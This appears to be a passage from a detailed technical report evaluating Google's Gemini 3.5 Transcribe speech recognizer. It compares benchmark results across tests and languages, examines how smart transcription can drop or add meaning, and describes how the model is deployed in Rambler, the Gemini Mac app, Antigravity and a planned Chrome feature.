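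Google said at launch that Gemini 3.5 Transcribe had improved the time to final transcript by 70% over Chirp 3, citing Artificial Analysis's measurement, but didn't give either time in seconds. A 70% reduction could mean a fall from 1 second to 0.3, which most people would notice in conversation, or from 0.2 seconds to 0.06, which few would. Google also promises "sub-second latency", but several rivals were already well below a second.

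Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) gave the rivals' results on 1 June, almost three months before Google's launch:

| Model | WER of final text | Time to final transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2, detecting the end of speech itself | 3.59% | 0.21 seconds |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64% | 0.14 seconds |
| Cartesia Ink-2, with an outside signal | 3.66% | 0.09 seconds |
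| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, live version (August) | 4.0% | 70% less than Chirp 3 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.7% | 0.06 seconds |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 0.02 seconds |

Google's model would have been slightly less accurate than Cartesia's and ElevenLabs' in June. It would have matched ElevenLabs' time of 0.14 seconds only if its predecessor took no more than about 0.47 seconds. Google Cloud's prices work out at about $8.90 per 1,000 minutes of live speech, more than the $6.50 for ElevenLabs' model and the $4 for Cartesia's with an outside signal.

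These comparisons may favor Google, because its rivals have had time to improve since June. ElevenLabs cut its error rate on recordings from 2.2% to 1.9% when it replaced Scribe v2 with Scribe v3, and it may have made similar progress on live speech.

The live version of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 50% more errors than the version for recordings, partly because it has to choose words before it has received all the audio. But Artificial Analysis also handles the earnings calls differently in the two tests. Models for recordings normally receive a whole call of 14 to 22 minutes, while most live models receive it in pieces of about 30 seconds. A model that has the whole call can use a clear mention of a name to recognize a mumbled one elsewhere. If Google's live model received the calls in short pieces, the 1.4-point gap between the two versions overstates how much transcribing live reduces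 accuracy.

### Languages other than English

Google's evidence for other languages comes from FLEURS, a public collection of recordings in 102 languages. It has about 12 hours of speech in each, according to LLM Stats, a website that tracks benchmark results. People read translations of the same sentences in every language, and Srivastav and colleagues classify the material as read text from Wikipedia. A model that does well on FLEURS can therefore transcribe clear, carefully worded sentences, but it may still transcribe a phone call in the same language poorly.

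Google reports that the version for recordings has a WER of 5.04% and the live version has a WER of 5.50%. The two results are much closer than in the English test. This may be because each FLEURS recording is a single sentence, which gives the version for recordings little extra context to use.

Both figures are averages over what Google calls "a set of top languages and locales". Neither the announcement nor Google DeepMind's *AI transcription*, a product page that repeats the figures, lists these languages or gives their number. Google says the model improves on Chirp 3 in this test but doesn't say by how much.

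Without the list of "top" languages, the average is weak evidence of accuracy in most of the languages Google advertises. "Top" probably means languages with many speakers or customers, which tend to have the most training data. Google Cloud marks only 23 of the 77 distinct languages as supported and the rest as experimental. If, hypothetically, the supported languages had an average WER of 5% and the other 54 had 20%, the average over all 77 would be 15.5%, but Google could still report 5% for a set of top languages. Real differences of that size would be unsurprising, given how poorly most recognizers do in languages with little training data. At least one user has complained to Google about a smaller language, in *Feedback on gemini-3.5-transcribe and Comparison with General Gemini Models on STT Accuracy*, a forum post about Slovak and Czech.

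Even within the set, an average error rate of 5% could include 2% in Spanish and 10% in Hindi. Error rates in different languages are also hard to compare. Finnish often uses one long word where English uses several, so a single wrong sound makes a larger share of the sentence count as wrong. Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so testers often count wrong characters instead of wrong words. Google doesn't say which method it used. A business that needs Thai or Swahili would learn more from an afternoon of testing the model on its own recordings than from the FLEURS average.

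### The Superwhisper test

Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026) compares speech recognizers on eight English datasets, most of which are public. Its average counts each dataset equally, regardless of how many recordings the dataset contains. Superwhisper first published results for Google's model on 27 August. The table shows them beside Superwhisper's results for Scribe v2, the older ElevenLabs model.

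| Dataset | Speech | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Other | Audiobooks, harder half | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Common Voice, Australian | Volunteers reading sentences | 4.6% | 2.8% |
| Phonetic vocabulary | Names that sound like common words | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Loquacious | Long conversational speech | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| Earnings 22 | Earnings calls | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous | Unscripted speech | 9.1% | 9.5% |
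| AMI Meetings | Meetings with distant microphones | 10.7% | 11.0% |
| Earnings 22 with vocabulary | Earnings calls, with a list of names | 15.8% | 12.5% |
| **Average** | | **8.2%** | **7.5%** |

Scribe v2 was more accurate on average, but Google's model matched or slightly beat it on meetings and unscripted speech. Google's model did worse mainly on recordings of people reading aloud and on earnings calls.

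Superwhisper chose the datasets and has an interest in the outcome, because it makes S1 Voice, the model that came first with an average of 6.6%. Google's model came fourth of six cloud services, behind S1 Voice, Scribe v2 and OpenAI's GPT Transcribe (7.8%) and ahead of Wispr Flow (8.7%) and Deepgram's Nova-3 (10.1%). But Superwhisper also publishes custom vocabulary tests in which its own model loses. S1 Voice recognized 83.3% of the names, compared with 87.6% for Google's model and 91.0% for Scribe v2. The results for other companies' models are probably more trustworthy than S1 Voice's first place, since Superwhisper has less reason to favour one rival over another.

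The model's worst result was 15.8%, on the earnings calls with vocabulary, compared with 8.8% on the earnings calls without it. The two results almost certainly come from different recordings, so the gap doesn't show that the vocabulary list increased errors. Superwhisper describes the dataset with vocabulary as the same earnings calls with the expected names supplied as a custom vocabulary. However, its *Wispr Flow (raw)* (2026) lists one set as "esb-earnings22" and the other as "contextual-earnings22" in the test-run labels.

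The second label matches a public test set that Durmus, Cen and colleagues introduced in *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026). They cut 760 clips of 15 seconds each from 55 earnings calls in the same collection, centring each clip on the name of a person, company or product. The clips start and stop in the middle of sentences and contain many more names than usual.

Other models also did much worse on this set. Wispr Flow's error rate rose from 8.6% to 16.2%, and that of Superwhisper's retired Ultra model rose from 8.3% to 20.7%. In Superwhisper's test of Whisper Large v2, an OpenAI model from 2022, the error rate rose from 19.2% to 35.4%. Products from five companies show the same pattern, so a fault in how Google's model handles custom vocabulary could not explain it.

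Missed names don't explain most of the errors either. A 15-second clip contains roughly 40 words, so a WER of 15.8% means about six errors per clip. The test clips contain two listed names each on average, and Google's model recognized 86.7% of them, so it missed about one name in every four clips. One likely cause of the other errors is imprecise cutting of the clips. Durmus and colleagues used software to estimate where each word falls in the audio, and if the estimate is slightly off, the reference transcript may include words that the clip cuts off. One wrong word at each end of a clip adds 5 percentage points to its error rate.

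The vocabulary list may still have caused some errors. Durmus and colleagues tested six other systems with and without a list, and all six recognized more names with it. The effect on overall WER was less consistent. OpenAI's older Whisper service made more errors with the list, and in one case it translated an English question into Swedish. A freely available version of Whisper filled most of one clip's transcript with the company name "Sify". Superwhisper's results don't include a run of the same clips without the list, so it is unclear whether Google's model had similar problems.

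Scribe v2 recognized 96.3% of the names in these clips, almost ten points more than Google's model. Google's model did better on the phonetic vocabulary set, with 88.6% against 85.7%. Google's custom vocabulary therefore seems to work about as well as its rivals', but it will probably still get roughly one listed name in eight wrong.

Superwhisper also measured how long a user waits for the text after dictating for 8 to 15 seconds. The median wait for Google's model was 1.54 seconds on 27 August. When Superwhisper updated its results a week later, the error rates were the same but the wait had grown to 2.34 seconds, compared with 0.86 seconds for Scribe v2. Google's model fell from 74 to 69 out of 100 on Superwhisper's combined score for accuracy and waiting time, the lowest of the six.

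Google's promise of sub-second latency applies to the live version, so these waits don't contradict it. Superwhisper reported speeds of up to 11 times real time, which is possible only if a test sends finished recordings. But the waits show that the model's speed of 102.5 times real time in the Artificial Analysis test is a poor guide to how long short dictation takes. At that speed, a 12-second clip would take about an eighth of a second, but uploading it and waiting for the server to respond take much longer. The model's processing time makes up most of the wait only for longer recordings.

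### Why the model scores 2.6% in one test and 8.2% in another

Other companies' models show the same gap, so its cause lies mainly in the tests:

| Model | Artificial Analysis | Superwhisper | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.2% | 7.5% | 5.3 points |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 8.2% | 5.6 points |
| OpenAI GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | 7.8% | 4.5 points |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 5.2% | 10.1% | 4.9 points |

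Corrections to the reference transcripts probably account for a good part of the model's low word error rate (WER). Artificial Analysis found that its corrections lowered the average model's WER by 3.5 points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 points on the earnings calls. Each dataset makes up a quarter of the score, so the corrections lowered the average model's overall WER by about 2.3 points. If they helped Google's model as much, it would have scored about 4.9% without them.

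Superwhisper doesn't mention correcting the transcripts of its public datasets. The earnings call transcripts are especially unreliable. Durmus and colleagues found that one transcriber had written the name of an Indonesian brokerage, BRI Danareksa, as "BRI Benelexa", so a model that got the name right would have been marked wrong. They corrected words in 29.5% of their clips. Scribe v2's results give a rough idea of how much such errors matter, because Superwhisper and Artificial Analysis both tested it on calls from the same collection. Its error rate was 4.1% with Artificial Analysis' corrected transcripts and 8.0% in Superwhisper's test. The two companies used different selections of calls, so the transcripts may not explain the whole difference.

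Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) found the same effect in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*. They corrected the transcripts of this well-known test set and used a more detailed scoring method. The best research system's error rate then fell to 2.3%, and even commercial products had error rates below 5%.

The two tests also use different kinds of recordings. Half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from people reading prompts, mostly in quiet rooms. Superwhisper gives a quarter of its weight to meetings and unscripted speech, on which Google's model had error rates of 10.7% and 9.1%. Artificial Analysis used to include meetings from the same AMI collection, but removed them in February 2026 because it found too many errors in the transcripts. Superwhisper's result for meetings therefore partly reflects those errors, but leaving meetings out also makes a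 test easier. The short clips full of names also have a large effect on the model's average in Superwhisper's test, which would be 7.2% without them.

Harder recordings can't fully explain the difference, though. Even on audiobooks, its easiest Superwhisper dataset, Google's model got 4.0%, well above its 2.6% average in the other test. Differences in scoring may account for some of this. Artificial Analysis has spent months adjusting its software to accept different ways of writing the same thing, while Superwhisper doesn't describe how it treats numbers, spelling variants or fillers. If it counts "colour" as an error for "color", or penalizes a model for leaving out an "um", every error rate in its table will be higher. But Scribe v2 got 2.5% on the same audiobooks, so Google's model also seems to have made some real mistakes there that Scribe v2 avoided.

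The 2.6% word error rate is probably the better guide for someone dictating short, planned messages in a quiet room. A rate closer to 10% is more realistic for a meeting around one microphone, although some of those errors will be the human transcriber's. Neither figure applies to smart transcription, which deliberately changes the speaker's wording.

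## How the model rewrites speech, and what can be lost

### Verbatim mode and smart transcription

By default, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe works in verbatim mode and writes down every word, including "um", "you know", repetitions and false starts. In smart transcription, according to Google's developer guide, it removes such disfluencies, applies corrections that the speaker makes aloud, arranges the text in paragraphs or lists, and cleans up grammar, punctuation, capitalization and flow.

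One of Google's examples begins "Um, so for the meeting, I think we should, uh, invite Alice" and continues "and, wait no, Bob and Carol". Verbatim mode keeps all of it. Smart transcription produces "For the meeting, I think we should invite Bob and Carol." In another example, the speaker names a first, second and third item, and the model formats them as a numbered list.

To tidy the invitation, the model has to determine what "wait no" cancels. Google's version removes Alice, which is the most natural reading. But the speaker had already said "and", so they may have been about to name a second guest and changed their mind about that person, in which case Alice should still be invited. Someone reading the verbatim text can see this ambiguity and ask about it, but the tidy version removes it.

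Smart transcription can also add information that the speaker didn't give. In Google's guide, a speaker moves a meeting to "Wednesday at two" and the model writes "Wednesday at 2:00 PM". That guess is almost certainly right for an office meeting. But if a nurse on a night shift dictated that a patient took a tablet "at two", meaning 2:00 AM, the same guess would make the record wrong by twelve hours.

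Since smart transcription comes without timestamps or speaker labels, a reader who doubts a tidy sentence can't click on it to hear the original audio. A developer could request a second, verbatim transcript with timestamps and match the two texts. That would raise the Google Cloud price for an hour of recorded speech from about 35 cents to about 70, and the matching would be hardest where the model had changed the most.

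### Why word error rate can't judge a rewrite

The spoken invitation has 18 words, or 16 after the scoring software removes "um" and "uh". The smart version has 11. It leaves out "so", "Alice", "and", "wait" and "no":

5 deletions ÷ 16 words = 31%

This is about twelve times the model's error rate in the Artificial Analysis test, even though the text matches what the speaker presumably wanted. If the model had mistakenly written "For the meeting, I think we should invite Alice and Carol," the WER would also be 31%, because that version also lacks five of the 16 words, even though it includes the wrong person and leaves out Bob. A version that dropped only "wait no" and included all three people would score better than the correct one.

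A tester can avoid most of this problem by using the intended message as the reference:

| Text | WER against the words spoken | WER against the intended message |
|---|---|---|
| Every word except the fillers | 0% | 45% |
| Google's smart version, inviting Bob and Carol | 31% | 0% |
| Hypothetical error, inviting Alice and Carol | 31% | 9% |
| Hypothetical error, inviting all three | 13% | 27% |

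The correct text now ranks first, but inviting Alice instead of Bob adds only 9% to the WER, the same as leaving out "the". WER against a verbatim transcript is therefore almost useless for judging smart transcription, and WER against the intended message is useful only if someone also checks which words are wrong.

### A test of both modes

Google gave no separate score for smart transcription when it announced the model. But Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested the live version in both modes in October and November 2026. One member of the research team read aloud 106 English messages that resembled chats, emails, notes and instructions to AI assistants. The reader sometimes repeated, skipped or changed words, so the researchers scored each transcript against both the script, which stood for the message the speaker meant to send, and a record of the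 words they said.

The table gives the results for the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room. The last four rows use the script as the reference.

| Measure | Verbatim mode | Smart transcription |
|---|---|---|
| WER against the words spoken | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| WER against the script | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Extra words | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Missing words | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Wrong words | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Error rate including capitals and punctuation | 9.1% | 8.8% |

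Smart transcription came much closer to the script, mainly because it left out repeats and self-corrections that the reader had added. Missing words rose by only two in a thousand, and some of those missing were never spoken, since the reader skipped 88 of about 10,800 words across the 106 messages. Measured against the words actually spoken, smart transcription did slightly worse than verbatim mode, as expected from a setting that leaves words out on purpose, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

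Google's examples show verbatim text with almost no punctuation. In this test, however, verbatim mode and smart transcription scored nearly the same when the researchers also counted mistakes in capitals and punctuation, so verbatim mode must have included punctuation. Someone who only wants properly punctuated text may therefore not need smart transcription.

The model also made few changes to fluent English. When Mansoor and colleagues ran both modes on recordings of 107 people reading the same passage in a normal voice, the error rate was 0.9% in verbatim mode and 0.8% with smart transcription. But the passage is well known, so it may have been in the model's training data.

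The results in other languages are less reassuring. Across ten sets of clips in Arabic, German, French, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish, missing words rose from 2.0% in verbatim mode to 3.2% with smart transcription. In most of these sets, people read prepared sentences, which contain few disfluencies to remove, so some of the extra missing words probably belonged in the text.

Smart transcription did much worse than verbatim mode on 300 recordings that joined clips in two languages, neither English. Even with both languages selected, smart transcription got fewer than a fifth of the words right in one of the two parts in 62% of recordings, compared with 36% in verbatim mode. These recordings are artificial because the speaker changes along with the language, and the figures include parts that the model translated instead of transcribing. But the gap is large enough that people who mix languages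 should compare the two modes before relying on smart transcription.

The main weakness of the English test is that it used one person reading from a script. Google advertises smart transcription for people thinking aloud, whose false starts are longer and harder to tell apart from what they mean to say. The test also doesn't show whether the missing words mattered.

Jiang, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticASR*, describe a test that could show this. It has 917 Chinese and English recordings, most of them with synthetic voices, and 6,637 multiple-choice questions about the resulting texts. Some questions test whether the fillers are gone, and others test whether the text keeps the speaker's final choice or everything that the corrections didn't affect. A transcript can lose points for leaving out or contradicting a fact, so it would lose more for dropping Bob than for dropping "so".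 In 129 of the recordings, the speech is already clean and the model should leave it unchanged. Jiang and colleagues published the test in July 2026, before Google released its model.

### A message that lost its first half

Soon after the release, a user of the discussion site Hacker News described a harmful omission on Google's Pixel 11 Pro phone. The user dictated "I hesitated to check it, I should have verified", and only "I should have verified" appeared. They tried a few times, and the first half vanished every time. They had included it to tell the other person they had thought about checking earlier. Without it, the message reads as if the idea came to them only afterwards.

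The model may have treated the sentence as a self-correction. People often correct themselves by starting again with the same word, as in "I'll call her, I'll email her", where the second half replaces the first. The dictated sentence also has two halves that begin with "I" and use verbs of similar meaning, but the speaker meant both. The user was probably dictating through Rambler, which may give the model its own instructions, so developers who use the Gemini API might get a different result.

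This user found the feature convenient for long, unplanned remarks but mostly disliked it, because it could "simplify" carefully chosen wording and change the meaning. In the same discussion, a user called k9294 said they dictated with the model all day and had never used a better one for accuracy, speed and formatting. But k9294 wrote that they had started Ottex, which appears to be a dictation product, and that the release was a big deal for them, so they have a commercial reason to praise the model.

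Both users may be describing their experience accurately. Someone who mostly dictates quick instructions to an AI assistant loses little if a clause disappears, while someone apologizing to a colleague may lose the point of the message. Neither comment shows how often the model drops something important. Users may also overlook many omissions, because the remaining text is grammatical and has no visible gap.

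### Experiments with other language models

Researchers have studied this kind of mistake more closely in other models. Teleki, Janjur and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Speech Reveals Structural Robustness Failures in SpeechLLM Backbones*, gave language models transcripts of English phone conversations in which annotators had marked every disfluency. The models received text instead of sound, so recognition errors couldn't affect the results. Their task was to delete the marked kinds of words and change nothing else. The researchers then calculated two scores:

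precision = disfluent words deleted ÷ all words deleted

recall = disfluent words deleted ÷ all disfluent words

If a model deletes 100 words and 80 of them are disfluent, its precision is 80%, and it has removed 20 words that belonged in the text. If the transcript contained 160 disfluent words, its recall is 50%, because it removed only half of them. A cautious model tends to have high precision and low recall, while a model that cuts too much tends to have low precision and high recall.

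OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did fairly well on both measures. Models trained to reason before they answer, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and the reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, deleted too many fluent words. Teleki and colleagues think these models tend to condense the meaning instead of preserving the wording, and advise against using them for literal clean-up. Larger models were generally more accurate than smaller ones in the same family, but made the same kind of mistake.

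The experiment didn't include any Gemini model. Gemini 3 Pro, the model behind Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, can reason before it answers, but Google doesn't say whether the transcription model does this. Google may also have trained it specifically to remove disfluencies. In the experiment, such training raised GPT-4o-mini's combined score for precision and recall from the mid-70s to the mid-90s out of 100. It also made the model worse at mathematics and general knowledge, which would matter much less in a model that only transcribes.

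Several models, even ones that can accept very long texts, also deleted far too much when they received a whole conversation. They did better when the researchers split it into pieces of about four sentences. If Google's model has the same weakness, smart transcription would be riskier for an hour-long lecture than for a text message.

Alibaba's speech recognizers have a setting much like smart transcription, which removes disfluencies and applies self-corrections while the model transcribes. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that the setting raised the readability of transcripts from 2.53 to 3.44 on an internal five-point scale. For the next version, the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports a faithfulness score of 3.44 for the polished text and 3.51 for the raw transcript.

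An average can hide rare, serious mistakes, so this trade may be worse than it looks. A drop of 0.07 points could mean that seven texts in a hundred lost one point each, or that two in a hundred lost three and a half points each and became almost useless. In the second case, someone who dictates twenty messages a day would get a badly distorted one every two or three days.

Alibaba also tried a two-step method, in which a separate language model rewrote the raw transcript. It scored 3.47 for faithfulness, so doing both jobs at once made little difference. Google's customers need the same two steps if they want tidy text with speaker labels. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) reports that language models correcting recognition errors without access to the audio also damaged transcripts that were already correct, and that this damage was not visible in overall WER.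 A developer who uses two steps should therefore count how often the second model spoils a correct passage, as well as how often it improves a bad one.

There is less evidence for languages other than English. *Mind the Pause* (2026) describes a language model for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi that was trained with a penalty for reproducing known disfluencies. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap in wording with fluent reference texts, it scored about two points higher than a model trained without the penalty. The penalty teaches a model to remove more, so it would also be important to check whether the model removes too much.

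Verbatim mode may not keep every word either. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 recognizers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter, scoring each against both a verbatim transcript and a transcript of the intended message. Nvidia's Canary model had the lowest WER against the intended message, at 13.9%, but its WER against the verbatim transcript was 22.0%. One of Nvidia's CTC models had the lowest WER against the verbatim transcript, at 17.2%, but scored 27.4% against the intended message.

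The two models had mostly the same training data, so the difference between their decoders probably explains much of this. Canary's decoder, like the one in Google's model, takes into account the words it has already written. Google's model might therefore also leave out some repeated syllables, even in verbatim mode. A speech therapist would need to test this before using the model's transcripts to count stutters.

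### When to tidy the text and when to keep every word

For messages and personal notes, smart transcription is usually the better choice. Few people want "ums" in a message to a colleague, and the speaker can check the text before sending it. Tidy text also helps when software will act on the words. Jiang and colleagues point out that abandoned remarks in a verbatim transcript can mislead an AI assistant, which might, for example, act on one and send Alice an invitation. Smart transcription also suits live captions, because viewers have little time to read and gain nothing from repeated words.

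In *Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs*, Toyin, Apampa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 people who stutter and 30 speech-language pathologists. The people who stutter generally found transcripts of their intended message more useful than verbatim ones, because they wanted help with communicating. The pathologists preferred verbatim transcripts, because they need to see the repetitions to assess a patient and plan treatment.

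Court cases and accident investigations need verbatim transcripts of evidence. Teleki and colleagues give the example of a witness who says "I uh I mean the other driver was — was going through the red light". A tidied transcript states the same fact but omits the hesitation. The witness may have been unsure or only nervous, and the people judging the evidence should be able to consider both possibilities.

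Even a clean-up that removes only disfluencies can change how a speaker comes across. Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, asked 18 people to judge the emotions in 80 remarks from phone conversations. For each remark, some heard the recording, some read a verbatim transcript and others read a version without the disfluencies. On a scale from 0 to 5, readers rated the intensity of sadness an average of 0.29 points higher in the clean text than in the verbatim text, and fear 0.21 points higher. No language model had rewritten the text, so accidental omissions can't explain these differences.

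These effects are small, and the researchers chose remarks with many disfluencies. The effects also differ in direction, since readers of the clean text gave a smaller share of negative labels than readers of the verbatim text. But readers of the clean text agreed more often on whether the speaker's feelings were positive or negative, at 67% compared with 61% for both the verbatim text and the recording. Clean text may make a speaker's feelings seem clearer than they were.

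In medicine, the right choice depends on who is speaking. A doctor who dictates a letter can use smart transcription and check the result, especially doses and times. A record of what a patient said should be verbatim. If a patient says "I take two, no, three tablets", smart transcription keeps only the three and removes the sign of uncertainty that might have led the doctor to check the prescription.

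Journalists and researchers should also quote from a verbatim transcript and check it against the recording. They may decide to leave out an "um", but they need to know what they removed. With smart transcription, they could quote words the speaker never said, such as the "PM" in Google's example.

An app could reduce the risk by showing both versions. *STEAMROLLER* (2026) describes interviews with 16 potential users of a transcription tool for people who stutter, a third of whom wanted to compare the original with the repaired version. Google's live version already sends provisional text before replacing it with the tidy sentence, so a dictation app could save the provisional text for the user to check. That text may contain recognition errors that the model later fixes, but it would probably be enough to show that half a sentence had disappeared.

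## Dictation in Google's products and the plan for Chrome

Most people who use Gemini 3.5 Transcribe probably never choose it by name. They tap a microphone in a Google product, and the model writes what they say. Besides Google's services for developers, the launch announcement covers three products that already used the model and one that Google planned to add:

| Product | What the model does there | Devices and languages | Date |
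|---|---|---|---|
| Rambler in Gboard | Dictation, spoken edits, changes of style | Pixel 11 and Pixel 10 phones, in some countries and languages | August 2026 (Pixel 11), November 2026 (Pixel 10) |
| Gemini app for Mac | Dictation in other apps, spoken commands | macOS, English only | Late July 2026 |
| Antigravity | Dictation that can draw on the screen and chat history | Google's programming tool | By 26 August 2026 |
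| Chrome | Dictation in any text field on a web page | Not announced | "Coming soon" on 26 August 2026 |

### Rambler in Gboard

Google announced Rambler in May 2026 as part of Gemini Intelligence, a group of AI features for Android. Brooks wrote in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (2026) that these features would come first to the latest Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones that summer. But when the Pixel 11 series went on sale on 20 August, starting at $899, Google offered Rambler only on those phones (Zack, *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*).

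On 10 November, Google began bringing Rambler to the Pixel 10, 10 Pro, 10 Pro XL and 10 Pro Fold (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop*). Some owners couldn't find it after the monthly update, but could get it by manually updating a system component called Android AI Core (Siddiqui, 2026, *Missing Gboard’s Rambler on your Pixel 10?*). Samsung is reportedly developing its own version for Galaxy phones (Bhatia, 2026, *Samsung's answer to Google's Rambler could be coming to Galaxy phones soon*).

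Google limits Rambler to "select countries and languages" but doesn't name them in its announcements. Keverenge lists India, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US as the countries where Gemini can carry out tasks such as booking a ride, but that list may not apply to Rambler. Brooks says people can mix languages, such as English and Hindi, within one message.

To dictate, the user opens a text box, taps a microphone icon with a small Gemini star, and talks. A coloured glow above the keyboard shows that the phone is listening (Droid Life, 2026). The text appears only after the user taps a tick to finish. In *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time*, Li (2026) compared this to sending a prompt to the Gemini app. The live version of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can send provisional text while a person is talking, so Google either hides that text or built Rambler on the version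 for recordings.

The user can then tap the microphone again and ask for changes in ordinary words. Rambler can correct a spelling, replace a phrase, shorten or expand the message, change its tone or add emoji. According to Li, the same button also adds more text, so the software has to determine whether new speech is part of the message or an instruction about it. For example, if someone ordering from a print shop adds "make that two copies", Rambler might change "one copy" earlier in the message. The user may have wanted that edit, or may have meant the shop to see the correction.

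After an edit, users can undo it or view the full transcript of the original, according to Droid Life. This could help people notice when Rambler has changed their meaning, for example by dropping a clause, as a Pixel 11 Pro user reported on Hacker News. But it would help only if the "original" includes the words that Rambler removed in its first clean-up. People who want their exact words can switch Gboard back to Standard, its older dictation system.

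Rambler can also use the words in a user's Gboard dictionary, which should help with unusual names, much like a developer's custom vocabulary. Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) reports that a test version of Gboard has a second dictionary for words Rambler has learned from the user's dictation.

### When Rambler works offline

Rambler doesn't always use Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. It relies on Google's servers for its polished text and switches to models on the phone when the internet connection is weak or missing. It also switches when the user reaches a usage limit, as Google confirmed to Android Authority for *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026). Google hasn't said how much dictation the limit allows, but it warns in a footnote to its Pixel 11 announcement that higher usage of some features may require a subscription.

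Offline, Rambler still handles basic punctuation, capitalization and cleanup, but not advanced style changes or complex spoken edits. Android Authority describes this mode as effectively the offline voice typing of earlier Pixel phones and presumes that it leaves in filler words, though the basic "cleanup" Google mentions could include removing some of them.

This makes complaints and praise about Rambler harder to interpret. A clumsy message may have come from the smaller offline system, especially if the person had a poor connection or had already dictated a lot that day. A reviewer judging Gemini 3.5 Transcribe through Rambler would need to check that the phone was online and below the limit.

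### The Gemini app for Mac

Google added dictation to its Gemini app for Mac in late July 2026, about a month before it publicly named the model. Leong (2026), in *Google Now Lets Mac Users Talk To Gemini In Virtually Any App*, reported that the feature arrived in version 1.88 of the app. The user holds down the Fn key and speaks, and a small floating bar shows a waveform. The app then tidies the speaker's words, as Rambler does, and inserts the text at the cursor, whether in a word processor, a design program or a file manager.

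The Mac app can also carry out spoken commands. According to iClarified's *Google Gemini for Mac Gains Voice Dictation and Screen-Aware AI Commands* (2026), users can create, rewrite and summarize text without leaving the current app. With the user's permission, Gemini can also view the screen, so a request such as "summarize this" can refer to what is shown there.

For harder tasks, the transcription model uses function calling, in which a language model writes a structured request naming a task and its details, and other software carries it out. If a user says "make a picture of a lighthouse at dusk", Gemini 3.5 Transcribe has to recognize this as a command and pass the description to a Gemini model that generates images. The picture then appears at the cursor. Google also gives the examples of summarizing files on the computer and reusing text from one app in another.

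This arrangement lets Google keep a fast model for speech and use slower, more capable ones only when a task needs them. It also changes the effect of a recognition error. The user can see and correct a misheard word in an email, but if the model mishears a file name, the user may get a fluent summary of the wrong document.

McNeal reported at launch that Google expected to bring function calling to the Gemini API soon.

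### Antigravity and AI Studio

Antigravity is a Google tool for directing AI agents that write and edit code. Dictation is unusually hard there because programmers give files names that few people would say in conversation. A programmer might say "open user config" when the file is named "usr_cfg.py". The sound alone doesn't determine the spelling, and a language model trained on ordinary text would probably write "user config".

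With the user's permission, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe can use the screen contents and chat history. Google says this helps it write file names, words from open documents and terms from the agents' "thoughts" (their written reasoning). For example, if "usr_cfg.py" is visible in a list of files, the model can use that spelling. The method resembles custom vocabulary, but the programmer doesn't have to prepare a list.

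Google promises "pinpoint" accuracy from the extra context but doesn't report error rates with and without it. The comparison would be useful because context can also mislead a model. If the screen shows "usr_cfg.py" and the programmer asks for a new file called "user config", the model might write the existing name.

Programmers can also use the model in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models. In its Build mode, they describe an app aloud, and an AI model writes the code.

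### Do Docs, Keep and Gmail use it?

McNeal's launch-day article for Android Authority reports that the model was "rolling out for everyone" in Search Live, Gemini Live, Google Docs, Keep and Gmail, as well as in the Gemini app and Gboard. Google's announcement mentions none of the first five. Under the heading "For everyone", it lists only the Mac app, Rambler and, later, Chrome.

Google's shorter list is probably right. According to a note on McNeal's article, Android Authority edited it to remove Gemini models that weren't launching yet, and the longer list may be left over from material about those models. Gemini Live and Search Live also fit a transcription model poorly because they are for spoken conversation, which requires a model that can answer questions.

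People can still dictate into Gmail, Keep or Docs with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. On a recent Pixel phone, Rambler works in any app that uses the keyboard, and on a Mac, the Gemini app inserts text wherever the cursor is. These features don't mean that Google has built the model into those three products, so someone who opens Gmail on a Windows laptop shouldn't expect to find it there.

### The plan for Chrome

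Chrome would bring the model to many more people because the browser runs on nearly every make of computer and phone. Google said on 26 August that Chrome users would soon be able to "talk to type in any web field". Its examples were dictating replies, drafting posts and writing prompts for Gemini in Chrome, the browser's AI assistant. Google gave no date and didn't say which devices, countries or languages would come first.

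It is unclear whether this had happened by early December 2026. News outlets appear not to have reported a launch since mid-September, which suggests that the feature hadn't reached most users. But Google often gives new Chrome features to a small share of users first, so a limited release could have gone unreported.

Two other Chrome features are easy to confuse with this plan. The first appeared in July, before Google announced the model. Pal (2026) reported in *Chrome is getting better at understanding the breaks and punctations* that the test version of Chrome 151 could add commas and full stops to dictated text without the user saying them aloud. This feature improves the punctuation of Chrome's existing voice recognition, and there is no sign that it uses Gemini 3.5 Transcribe.

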